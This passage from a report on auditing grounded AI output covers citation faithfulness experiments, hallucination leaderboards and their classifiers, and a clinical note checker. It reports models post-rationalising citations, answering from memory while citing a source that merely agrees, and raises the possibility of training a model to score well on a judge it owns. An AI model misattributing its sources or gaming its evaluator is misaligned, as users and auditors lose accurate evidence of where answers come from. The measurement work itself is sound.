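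When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it the first time, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues took this as evidence of post-rationalisation, because a stray phrase should not lead the model to cite a document. However, they did not report how often the model would have cited the same documents without the phrase.

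### The experiment with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes four consecutive words from one of these sentences and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
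3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage among the five.
4. Software finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that mentions the role. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

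To isolate the effect of the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

When the passage is one of the original five, the second term is always zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model ran without randomness, so it would repeat its first answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence.

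| Question set | Citations that moved, base model | Attributable rate, base model | Attributable rates, three search agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 12.8–14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 7.5–13.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 13.6–18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 3.6–5.9% |

The rate on RAGTruth is much lower for every model. RAGTruth's passages come from the wider web and its answers are longer, but the researchers could not tell which difference explains the lower rate. A model's rate on one collection is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

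Wallat and colleagues also used NQ (Natural Questions). For relevant but uncited documents, they found a rate of 57%, while Khan and Bhuyan found 14%. The missing control cannot explain this gap, because the control rate for such documents is zero. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the model repeated the phrase, which happened 63–70% of the time. As a share of all cases, their rate would still be at least 36%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, the phrases and the scoring.

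The control made a large difference when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. This rate alone does not show post-rationalisation, because the model cited the same passages 100% of the time without the planted words, the researchers having chosen them for being cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence that the words came from, the attributable rate was 11–20%. The 55% in the original study concerns the same kind of document and may partly reflect the same artefact.

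### Training for correct answers did not help

The three search agents in the table are versions of the same Qwen model that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this method, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether such training also makes citations more faithful.

They found no sign that it does. In eleven of the twelve comparisons with the base model, the difference was not statistically significant. In the twelfth, the R-Search agent did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9% against the base model's 2.9%. This is unsurprising, since a model that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for its answer.

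The experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, though. It could reliably detect only differences of at least about seven percentage points, which on NQ would mean halving the rate. For the Search-R1 agent, the NQ results are compatible with anything from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

The conditions were also unusual for the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but here received five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two models answered partly different sets of questions. Since all four models have 7 billion parameters, the results may not apply to the much larger models in commercial products.

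### What a moved citation proves

A changed citation does not prove that the model ignored the passage it first cited. In the Joker example, the model may have read Ledger's name in the passage about him both times, then cited the cartoon because it contained the opening words of the sentence. The answer would then depend on the right passage, even though the choice of citation was superficial. Khan and Bhuyan write that "the model knew the answer", but they report no test in which it answered without passages.

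The new citation might be defensible. The prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the altered summary, which is about the Joker, does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applies. Whether it applies depends largely on which four words the software happened to pick. "Batman The Dark Knight", for example, would not have supported the claim that Ledger played the part.

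A citation that stays the same also does not prove that the model used the passage. A model that answers from memory and then looks for matching words may well cite the same passage both times. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%, and the abstract's claim that "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful" on Wikipedia-based questions is too strong. The experiment does show that a few words can change the citation without changing the answer, so the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

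Layout can have a similar effect. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of AI search agents, turned prose documents into lists without adding, removing or reordering a word. This alone shifted citation credit by an estimated 6.7 percentage points.

### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran each question twice. In one run the model received a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a component at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the model towards or away from adding a citation.

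The decision to cite relied heavily on matching names. An early layer in effect marked "Uganda" as a word in both the document and the question, and later layers used that mark. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified by 20% the components they had identified, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed.

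This is consistent with the idea that the model cites through a process parallel to answering, not derived from it, but does not prove it, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. They also mapped the citation process with only one document in the prompt, so their account is better at explaining when the model cites than which of five passages it picks.

Memory is not always a bad sign either. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found that correct citations in two Llama models went with stronger activity in the layers that researchers associate with stored knowledge. They suggest that the model may be checking what it reads against what it has learned. "Correct" here means only that the source supports the statement, so the finding does not show that those citations were faithful. But it does mean that an auditor could not identify bad citations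 just by looking for signs of memory.

### Removing the cited passage

If a passage produced a statement, removing it should make the statement less likely. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn this into two measures, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the statement:

necessity = log p(statement | all passages) − log p(statement | all except the cited ones)

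sufficiency = log p(statement | only the cited passages) − log p(statement | all passages)

A high necessity score means the statement becomes much less likely without the cited text. A sufficiency score near or above zero means the cited text alone keeps the statement about as likely as before. Chuang and colleagues used the sum of the two scores to select better citations and to train a model to produce them. This raised a combined measure of recall and precision by up to 5.3 points. That measure scores whether the cited text supports the statement, so the gain does not show that the citations became more faithful.

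Removing a passage is an imperfect test of whether the model used it. If two passages name Ledger and the one the model used is removed, the model can still get the answer from the other. It may also answer from memory when a passage is missing, even though it relied on the passage when it was there.

Some removal tests suggest that systems use the sources they cite. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested an agent that explores a network of linked facts, using a model with 119 billion parameters. The agent answered 19 of 25 questions correctly. It answered 9 correctly after the researchers removed everything it had cited, and 21 after they instead removed the same number of uncited items at random. With only the cited items available, it answered 17 correctly, which suggests that it had also drawn on material it did not cite.

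The sample is small, and the researchers first excluded five questions that the model could answer without any documents. Excluding them makes sense for studying how the agent uses the network, but it removes the questions on which post-rationalisation is most likely.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer in which one cited source had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. This is a single example, and the method normally sets the threshold for "influential" at the median score, so about half of the passages will count as influential for any answer.

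### Altering the cited passage

A tester can also change a fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes with it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date or other number wherever it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model repeated the false date, so it had used them. For a question about the Seljuk Empire, the altered passages gave 1866, but the same model answered 1037, the true date of the empire's founding, and still cited two of those passages.

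Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of classifiable answers came from the model's memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of these answers. The share of answers from memory rose as the new date moved further from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Rejecting a wildly wrong date may be reasonable, so 4.6% is probably the better estimate of how often this model ordinarily relies on memory.

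Small mistakes in the method can also distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so the true date could still appear in a heading. Correcting this lowered the rate for the same Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. Larger models may also detect the alterations. The largest one in the study flagged the altered passages in about a quarter of cases, with one answer including the words "this could be an error in the provided information".

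In the study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is also the base model in the planting experiment, could supply 220 of the original values without any passages, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. So even if the model had memorised who played the Joker, it may well have taken the name from the passage about Ledger. The two experiments used different questions, but together they suggest that some of the citations that moved were attached to answers the model had taken from its passages.

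Removing passages worked poorly by comparison. Abbas and colleagues removed one passage at a time and used the drop in the answer's probability to identify answers the model gave from memory. This method ranked a random pair of answers correctly only 54–67% of the time, while guessing would get 50%.

They also report that automatic checks of whether a passage supports an answer did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and picks a passage that agrees. But in their test the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a good checker should have caught many of those answers. The result is therefore better evidence that these checkers were weak than that post-rationalisation defeated them. In ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory agree, even a perfect support checker could not show which one the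 answer came from.

### Should an auditor care if the citation is correct?

There is a good case for ignoring whether the system used the source it cites. If the document supports the statement, the statement is not a fabrication, even if the system did not use that document to produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes sources that support an output from sources that influenced the model, which in that paper means its training data. A source that supports a sentence would still support it if another model had written it. A tenant who reads in clause 4 that the notice period is two months can rely on the lease, however the software produced its answer.

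Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage that did not produce a claim cannot confirm it. That seems wrong in the tenant's case, but their worry matters more when documents disagree. Suppose a later amendment extends the notice period to three months. A model that writes "two months" from memory can still cite clause 4. The clause supports the sentence, so the citation passes a support check, but a tenant who relies on the answer will give too little notice.

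Wallat, Heuss and colleagues argue that faithful citations let people judge an answer by the credibility of its source (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, 2025, the published version of the original study). Readers do seem to discount bad citations when they check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers whose random citations they had checked no more than answers without citations, although the comparison included only 193 such answers. However, checking does not protect readers from a correct but unfaithful citation, because the source does contain the statement.

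Faithfulness also matters if the vendor has promised it. For instance, Thomson Reuters claims that its system avoids hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, which is a claim about what the system uses as well as what its sources support.

For an auditor, the most practical concern is that a system answering from memory may do well in a test and badly on other documents. Suppose the lease assistant always writes "two months" from memory and cites the clause on notice. If the auditor tests it on 100 leases with that standard term, every citation will be correct, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. But if one tenant in ten has a different notice period, the assistant will be wrong for 10% of tenants. A random sample of real leases would probably expose this, but auditors often have to use documents they choose themselves, and the documents customers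 upload may change after the audit.

An auditor therefore has reason to look for reliance on memory, but does not need to report a rate of unfaithful citations, which none of these methods can yet measure well. A simpler approach is to change the notice period throughout some of the test leases to another plausible figure and ask the same questions again. Any answer that still gives the old period and cites the altered clause is misgrounded, and the auditor can count it as a fabrication without knowing how the model produced it.

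## A public ranking of models by unsupported summaries

An auditor who alters test leases must still read every answer, and the legal audits stayed small largely because people had to grade them. Vectara, a company that sells grounded systems, uses software to do the grading. Since 2023 it has published the Hallucination Leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often their summaries of an article contain something the article does not support. The test has no search step. The prompt always contains the right document, so any fabrication comes from generation.

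### How the ranking works

Vectara gives each model the text of an article and asks for a concise summary. Vectara's own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that do. Each summary is counted once, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten invented sentences.

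Grading the summaries with software makes a test this large possible. The current set has 7,731 articles, and a person who spent five minutes on each summary would need about 644 hours to grade a single model. Vectara keeps the articles private to limit tuning to the test, so outsiders cannot check the software's verdicts.

Vectara excludes articles that a model declines to summarise from the model's hallucination rate, and reports a separate answer rate. The effect can be large. If a model summarises 95% of the articles and hallucinates in 5% of those summaries, its hallucination rate is 5%, but it would have been 9.75% if the model had attempted the rest and got them all wrong.

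Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of its announcement of the current leaderboard. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* also ranked one of the company's own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth, with a rate of 0.9%. There is no evidence that Vectara favoured it, but a company that owns the judge can train a model to score well on it more easily than its competitors can. To their credit, Vectara's researchers have also published some of the strongest evidence against their own classifier.

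### Three ways to check a summary

HHEM works like an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It reads the document and the summary together and outputs one number. Developers train such classifiers on pairs of texts labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Human labels are scarce, so the developers of MiniCheck, a rival to HHEM, had GPT-4 write faulty examples. These classifiers can be small and run with little compute. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot.

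Another method splits the summary into statements and checks each one against the document. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for testing grounded systems, does this with a language model. The third approach is to give a language model the document and the whole summary and have it decide whether the document supports everything in the summary.

The lease from the beginning of this report shows how the three differ. Clause 2 lets the landlord deduct the cost of repairs from the deposit. Suppose a model summarises the lease like this: "The tenant pays £900 a month and a £900 deposit, which the landlord returns in full when the tenancy ends. The tenant may leave on two months' written notice." Everything is right except "in full".

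An entailment classifier might give this summary a score of 0.7, because nearly all of it matches the lease. The summary would then pass at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.8.

A splitting method would produce four statements, about the rent, the deposit, its return and the notice period. The source document supports three of them, so the summary scores 75%, or fails if the tester requires every statement to pass. But the splitting step can also go wrong. If the model that rewrites the statements shortens the unsupported third statement to "The landlord returns the deposit when the tenancy ends", the error disappears before anyone checks it, and the summary scores 100%.

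A language model acting as judge might reply that the summary is inconsistent because clause 2 allows deductions. Unlike a classifier, it can give a reason that a person can check. However, a more lenient judge might treat "in full" as loose wording and pass the summary.

None of these methods is best on every collection of summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on four collections with human labels. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's sensitivity and specificity. A detector that passes every summary scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random. Splitting raised the open version of HHEM from 52.6% to 66.7% on the hardest collection but lowered it from 76.6% to 73.2% on the oldest. GPT-4o, reading whole summaries, had the best average across all four, at 77.4%.

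### New articles, new rates

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents, with a median length of roughly 217 words. Vectara computed the rates on the 831 that every model summarised. Some passages could easily mislead a model. In one that Bao and colleagues reproduce, a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, comes before a sentence about *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary wrongly said that the song was on the album.

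By 2025 the leading models' rates were close together. AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B ranked first at 0.6%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting ranked thirteenth at 1.4%, a difference of about seven summaries on 831 documents.

Vectara therefore built a larger and harder set in late 2025. The articles run to as many as 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high, and its example of a difficult text is a passage from a technical manual about the boot settings of a chip. It also changed the prompt. These are the published rates for some of the models:

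| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for the May 2025 version) | Above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not listed | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not listed | 13.6% |

The order changed along with the rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, ranked behind 43 models on the old set but first on the new one. Anyone who chose gpt-oss-120b over Flash-Lite in August for its lower rate would have chosen Flash-Lite a few months later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to what to buy now.

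Several models that reason at length did badly on the new set, which may mean they are worse at sticking to a document. But Vectara changed the articles and the prompt at the same time, and the classifier may also raise more false alarms when a model rewords its source more freely. People would have to label a sample of the new summaries to tell these explanations apart.

Even the effect of document length depends on the set. On the new set, rates generally rise with article length. When Bao and colleagues examined hard cases from the old set, they found that some models hallucinated more on shorter passages, apparently because they padded their summaries with extra information. Few of those passages were longer than 400 words, so the two results do not contradict each other.

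A hallucination rate therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. As with legal questions, the mix of easy and hard cases matters. A model that fails on 5% of simple articles and 15% of complex ones would have a rate of about 10% on Vectara's roughly even mix, but 15% for a chip maker that summarises only complex manuals. The larger number of articles reduces the margin of error due to chance, to about 0.4 percentage points either way for a rate of 3.3%, but the result still applies only to articles like those in the set.

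### A new classifier, the same summaries

The rate also depends on the judge, and an accident of record-keeping shows by how much. An edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* from November 2023 used the first version of HHEM, while the August 2025 edition used version 2.1. For four older models, the average length of the summaries is the same in both editions to a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the summaries it already had:

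| Model | Average length | Rate in 2023 | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 words | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 words | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 words | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 words | 5.6% | 11.3% |

The smallest Llama model's rate went from less than twice GPT-4's to more than six times GPT-4's, apparently with no change in its summaries. The second classifier is probably more accurate, because the open version of HHEM 2.1 averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy across the four collections that Tamber and colleagues used, compared with 59.8% for its predecessor. Neither is accurate enough to determine whether a model hallucinates in 2% or 4% of its summaries.

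Testers can correct a measured rate for a judge's errors if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Vectara's announcement gives neither figure for the new articles.

### How detectors do on hard cases

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues ran five automatic detectors, including the open version of HHEM and GPT-4o, on summaries from the old leaderboard and kept passages with summaries the detectors disagreed on. People then labelled 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages.

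The best detector in the published version of the study, RAGAS with GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Vectara's commercial classifier reached 55.3%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Bao and colleagues report that for nine of the 13 detectors they analyzed, more than 70% of the errors were clear, unwanted hallucinations that the detector had passed as consistent. A leaderboard that relied on such a detector would make models look more faithful than they are, at least on this kind of summary.

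These figures overstate the problem for everyday use. The researchers chose passages on which detectors had disagreed, so the detectors used to choose them were bound to score badly. But a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which was not used in the selection, also scored only 55.7% when Tamber and colleagues tested it on whole summaries. Detectors also score poorly on ordinary cases. The open version of HHEM scored 64.4% on summaries from RAGTruth, even though Vectara had trained it on that collection's training portion.

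Even if the leaderboard's hallucination rates are wrong, its ranking could still be right, for example if the classifier misses the same share of every model's hallucinations. Bao and colleagues found that the leaderboard's order generally agreed with the order from their human labels. When they counted every kind of hallucination, the two orders differed on only 5 of the 45 pairs of models in their table.

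Tamber and colleagues later made a similar comparison and found 16 pairs reversed, when a random order would reverse 22 or 23 on average. The two papers seem to have used different editions of the leaderboard. The edition in the first paper ranks Llama 3.1 70B above Qwen2.5-7B. By August 2025 the leaderboard had reversed them, with rates of 5.0% for Llama and 2.8% for Qwen, even though human annotators had found unwanted hallucinations in 48% of the Llama model's summaries and 73% of the Qwen model's. The human labels cover only hard cases, so the leaderboard's order could still be right for ordinary articles. But it is weak evidence for a buyer choosing between two models a few points apart.

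### When people disagree about what is unsupported

Some of the detectors' apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as a hallucination. FaithBench labels these cases "benign" when common knowledge or reasoning supports the added content, and "questionable" when people could reasonably disagree about whether there is a hallucination.

The annotators' instructions include examples. Summarizing a train's delay of 2 hours and 45 minutes as "almost 3 hours" is questionable. Using the name Joe Biden when the passage mentions President Biden is benign, as is describing a university's student body as diverse when the passage gives only the percentages of minority and out-of-state students.

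The line between benign and unwanted is hard to draw consistently. One passage named the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* without stating that it was a film. A summary called it a film, and the human label was benign. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries as of 22 February 2020. A summary referred to cases of "the disease", and the label was unwanted because the passage did not specify a disease. Most readers would make both inferences without noticing, and it is hard to think of a principle that allows the first but forbids the second.

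Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 when they considered only summaries labelled consistent or unwanted. Adding benign as a third category lowered it to 0.68. It was 0.58 when they instead used questionable as the third category and counted benign summaries as consistent.

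A vendor making a claim about fabrication has to decide whether these cases count. Vectara takes a strict approach in its new prompt, telling models "Do not infer" and not to use their internal knowledge, so calling *Finding Dory* a film is a violation. But as Vectara describes the scoring, HHEM compares the summary with the article without any such rule, so which inferences count depends in practice on the classifier's training, the details of which Vectara keeps confidential.

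### Giving the judge worked examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve on existing detectors with FaithJudge, a language model that judges a summary after reading other summaries of the same article and the mistakes human annotators marked in them. For each FaithBench summary, it read the nine others of the same article.

This helped a great deal. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, at its high reasoning setting, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%. The best result without the examples was 68.8%. Both figures leave out the benign and questionable summaries. The judge's verdicts on all 750 show what happened to those:

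| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

FaithJudge flagged 421 summaries, or 56%. The human rate is 53% if only unwanted hallucinations count, and 73% if questionable and benign ones count too. The judge's total is close to the stricter human count partly by luck, because its errors mostly cancel out. It missed 74 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and flagged 99 that had none. These errors would not cancel out on a collection with fewer hallucinations to miss and more sound summaries to flag.

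The method also requires people to annotate several summaries of every article first. This is practical for a fixed benchmark, which reuses the same articles for each new model, but not for checking summaries of a hospital's records or a tenant's lease as they arrive. More examples made the judge more sensitive, so it would presumably be less accurate on an article with only one or two annotated summaries.

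### FACTS Grounding and its three judges

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark differs from Vectara's leaderboard in using long documents, a variety of requests about them, and several judges. It also counts evasive answers as failures, even when the document fully supports them. For example, if a tenant asks which clauses of a lease are unusual and the model replies that the lease has five clauses, the reply fails because it is useless to the tenant.

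Vectara's leaderboard has no equivalent rule. It reports refusals separately, but a summary that mentions only the safest facts, or copies sentences from the article, can score perfectly. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that any test of faithfulness alone has the same weakness. In their own ranking, they count invalid responses, such as those that do not meaningfully summarise the article, as hallucinations. This removes the weakness, but the score no longer measures only fabrication, because a model that scores 80% might have fabricated in a fifth of its answers or failed to answer a fifth of the questions.

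The original judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Using three was meant to limit the effect of a judge's bias toward its own output, a concern when Google runs a benchmark that ranks Google's models. Tamber and colleagues looked for this bias among their own judges and found little sign of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini, while o3-mini and a Llama model both ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

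Combining several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Tamber and colleagues took a majority vote of three models, each given the worked examples. Individually, the models had balanced accuracies of 73%, 78% and 80%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached roughly 86%. It reached 81%, so the models must often have been wrong about the same summaries. Adding o3-mini to the vote resulted in 80%, below the 84% that o3-mini reached alone. With another set of three judges that included o3-mini, voting improved the results in some cases, but o3-mini alone was better at judging answers to questions from RAGTruth.

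FaithBench and FaithJudge also tested prompts from FACTS Grounding on the hard summaries. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues used one that asks the judge to reason before it decides. Four OpenAI models scored between 52% and 59% with it, and all four did better with a simpler prompt. Bao and colleagues guess that the reasoning led the judges to make mistakes. In FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues used a different prompt from the same benchmark, and GPT-4o scored 65.9% with it, slightly better than with the alternative they tried. The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable because Tamber and colleagues had removed the ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier.

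On older and easier collections, GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt scored between 76% and 83%. Its weakness is therefore mainly subtle errors, such as a date attached to the wrong event. One FaithBench passage states that the actor Sheryl Lee completed the revival of *Twin Peaks* in 2016 and gives 2017 in brackets as the year of the series. A summary states that she reprised her role in 2017. Every name and date in the summary appears in the passage, so a judge has to notice that the summary attaches the wrong year to her work. FaithBench passages are mostly a few hundred words long. The documents in FACTS Grounding are much longer, so a judge has to search more text for the right sentence and has more chances to mistake a wrong one for support.

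## A checker that catches 97% of unsupported statements

Vectara's commercial detector did little better than guessing on FaithBench's hard summaries. Abridge, a US company whose software drafts clinicians' notes from the audio of medical appointments, reports a much better result for its own detector. Its August 2025 white paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, reports that the detector catches 97% of unsupported statements (its sensitivity), compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The white paper does not give the failure rate of the finished notes, which a hospital needs to know.

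### How Abridge built and tested its checker

Abridge's software transcribes the conversation and drafts a note from the transcript and the patient's record. The detector, a language model trained on more than 50,000 examples, then puts each statement in one of five categories:

- directly supported
- a reasonable inference
- a questionable inference
- unmentioned
- contradicted

If the conversation covered only metformin and a blood-sugar test, "diabetes" in the note is a reasonable inference. A separate scale rates the harm an unsupported statement could do as major, moderate or minimal.

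A second system reads the detector's reasons for flagging a statement, then corrects the statement, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient says they take Prozac and then corrects this to Lexapro. The system changes Prozac to Lexapro in the draft. The clinician reviews the result before it enters the record. Abridge does not claim that its notes are error-free, and describes bringing errors "to near zero" as a long-term aim.

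The five categories are sensible, but the white paper does not say which of them count as unsupported in the 97%. That choice can matter a lot. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites research by another vendor in which counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

The 97% comes from an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 "realistic" encounters. The benchmark contains realistic statements from clinical notes and modified versions of them that are "unsupported to varying degrees". So the errors Abridge describes are altered statements, not mistakes its drafting model made. In the white paper, Abridge does not say whether people or software altered the statements, or who decided how unsupported each one was. It mentions over a thousand hours of annotation and validation by physicians, but that figure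 is for the system as a whole.

Altering statements is an easy way to produce thousands of known errors. But changing a dose from 20 to 40 milligrams creates a plain conflict with the transcript, whereas a drafting model is more likely to make mistakes where the conversation is confusing. If Abridge altered its training examples in the same way, its detector was also trained on this kind of error, while GPT-4o was not.

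Abridge also gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every statement would catch 100% of the errors, and GPT-4o may have caught fewer partly because it flagged less. Without the false-alarm rates, nobody can tell which detector is better, even though Abridge is right that missing 18% of errors is six times as bad as missing 3%.

The detector can't catch errors that are already in the transcript. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an earlier white paper by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, reports that Abridge's speech recognition captured 97.0% of medical terms on one internal test. If the software transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, the note can match the transcript and still misstate what the patient said.

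The figures may also be out of date. On its home page, Abridge now reports results with GPT-5.5, a much newer model than the one in the comparison.

### How many errors the drafts contain

The value of a 97% catch rate depends on how often the drafts are wrong. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors count the errors in clinical notes written by a language model. The researchers all worked for Tortus, a company that was developing its own note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare different instructions to GPT-4. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

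Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out relevant information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

There were about 3.8 omitted sentences per note and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. The percentages above differ by only a little over a factor of two because they have different denominators. A detector of unsupported statements does not detect omissions, and a corrector that deletes doubtful statements may create more of them.

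The 1.47% pools results from different experiments. One, in which the model had to list the facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The total also appears to include an experiment on notes that clinicians wrote themselves. The best configurations had far fewer hallucinations. One had three in 25 notes, two of them major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of human note-takers. But they picked that configuration after seeing the results, and 25 notes is a small sample. Even if they had picked it in advance, two bad notes in 25 would leave an upper bound of about 23% on the rate of bad notes.

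Fox and colleagues tested three unnamed commercial products on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. They found at least one error in 31.3% of 565 notes. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In another case, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed it to a wrist brace, and two products recorded that the splint had been applied. This is the same kind of mistake as in Abridge's Prozac example.

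The two studies' results are closer than 1.47% and 31.3% make them look. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would have been affected. The 31.3% also includes omissions, which made up 23% of the audit's confirmed errors.

The measured error rate also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Fox and colleagues had one model propose possible errors, then told that model and a second one to reject every proposal they defensibly could. This procedure found errors in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. They then told the first model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes found to have an error rose to 96.5%, and the share of proposals that the first model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

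### What remains after the checker

An error can survive because the detector misses it or because the corrector fails to fix it:

remaining errors = errors in drafts × (share missed + share caught × share not fixed)

Here are three invented products, with figures per 100,000 sentences:

| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in drafts | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share caught | 97% | 82% | 97% |
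| Share of caught errors fixed | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Missed | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Caught but not fixed | 97 | 16 | 388 |
| **Remaining** | **127** | **52** | **418** |

Product B has the worst detector but the fewest remaining errors, because its drafts are better. Product C has the same detector as Product A but leaves more than three times as many errors. In both A and C, the detector had caught most of the errors that remain. Ranking the three products by catch rate alone would therefore give the wrong order.

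The corrector can also damage sound sentences, and Product A's drafts contain 99,000 of them. If the detector wrongly flags 5%, the corrector receives 4,950 false alarms. If it damages 2% of those, it adds 99 errors, bringing the total to 226 per 100,000 sentences. The notes in the Tortus study averaged 29 sentences. If errors are independent, about one in 16 finished notes of that length would still contain an error.

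For Abridge, only the first of these shares is public, and only for altered statements. The white paper gives no error rate for the drafts or the finished notes, and no success rate for the corrector. Clinicians will catch some of the remaining errors, but the white paper does not report what share.

### Checking the notes that nobody flagged

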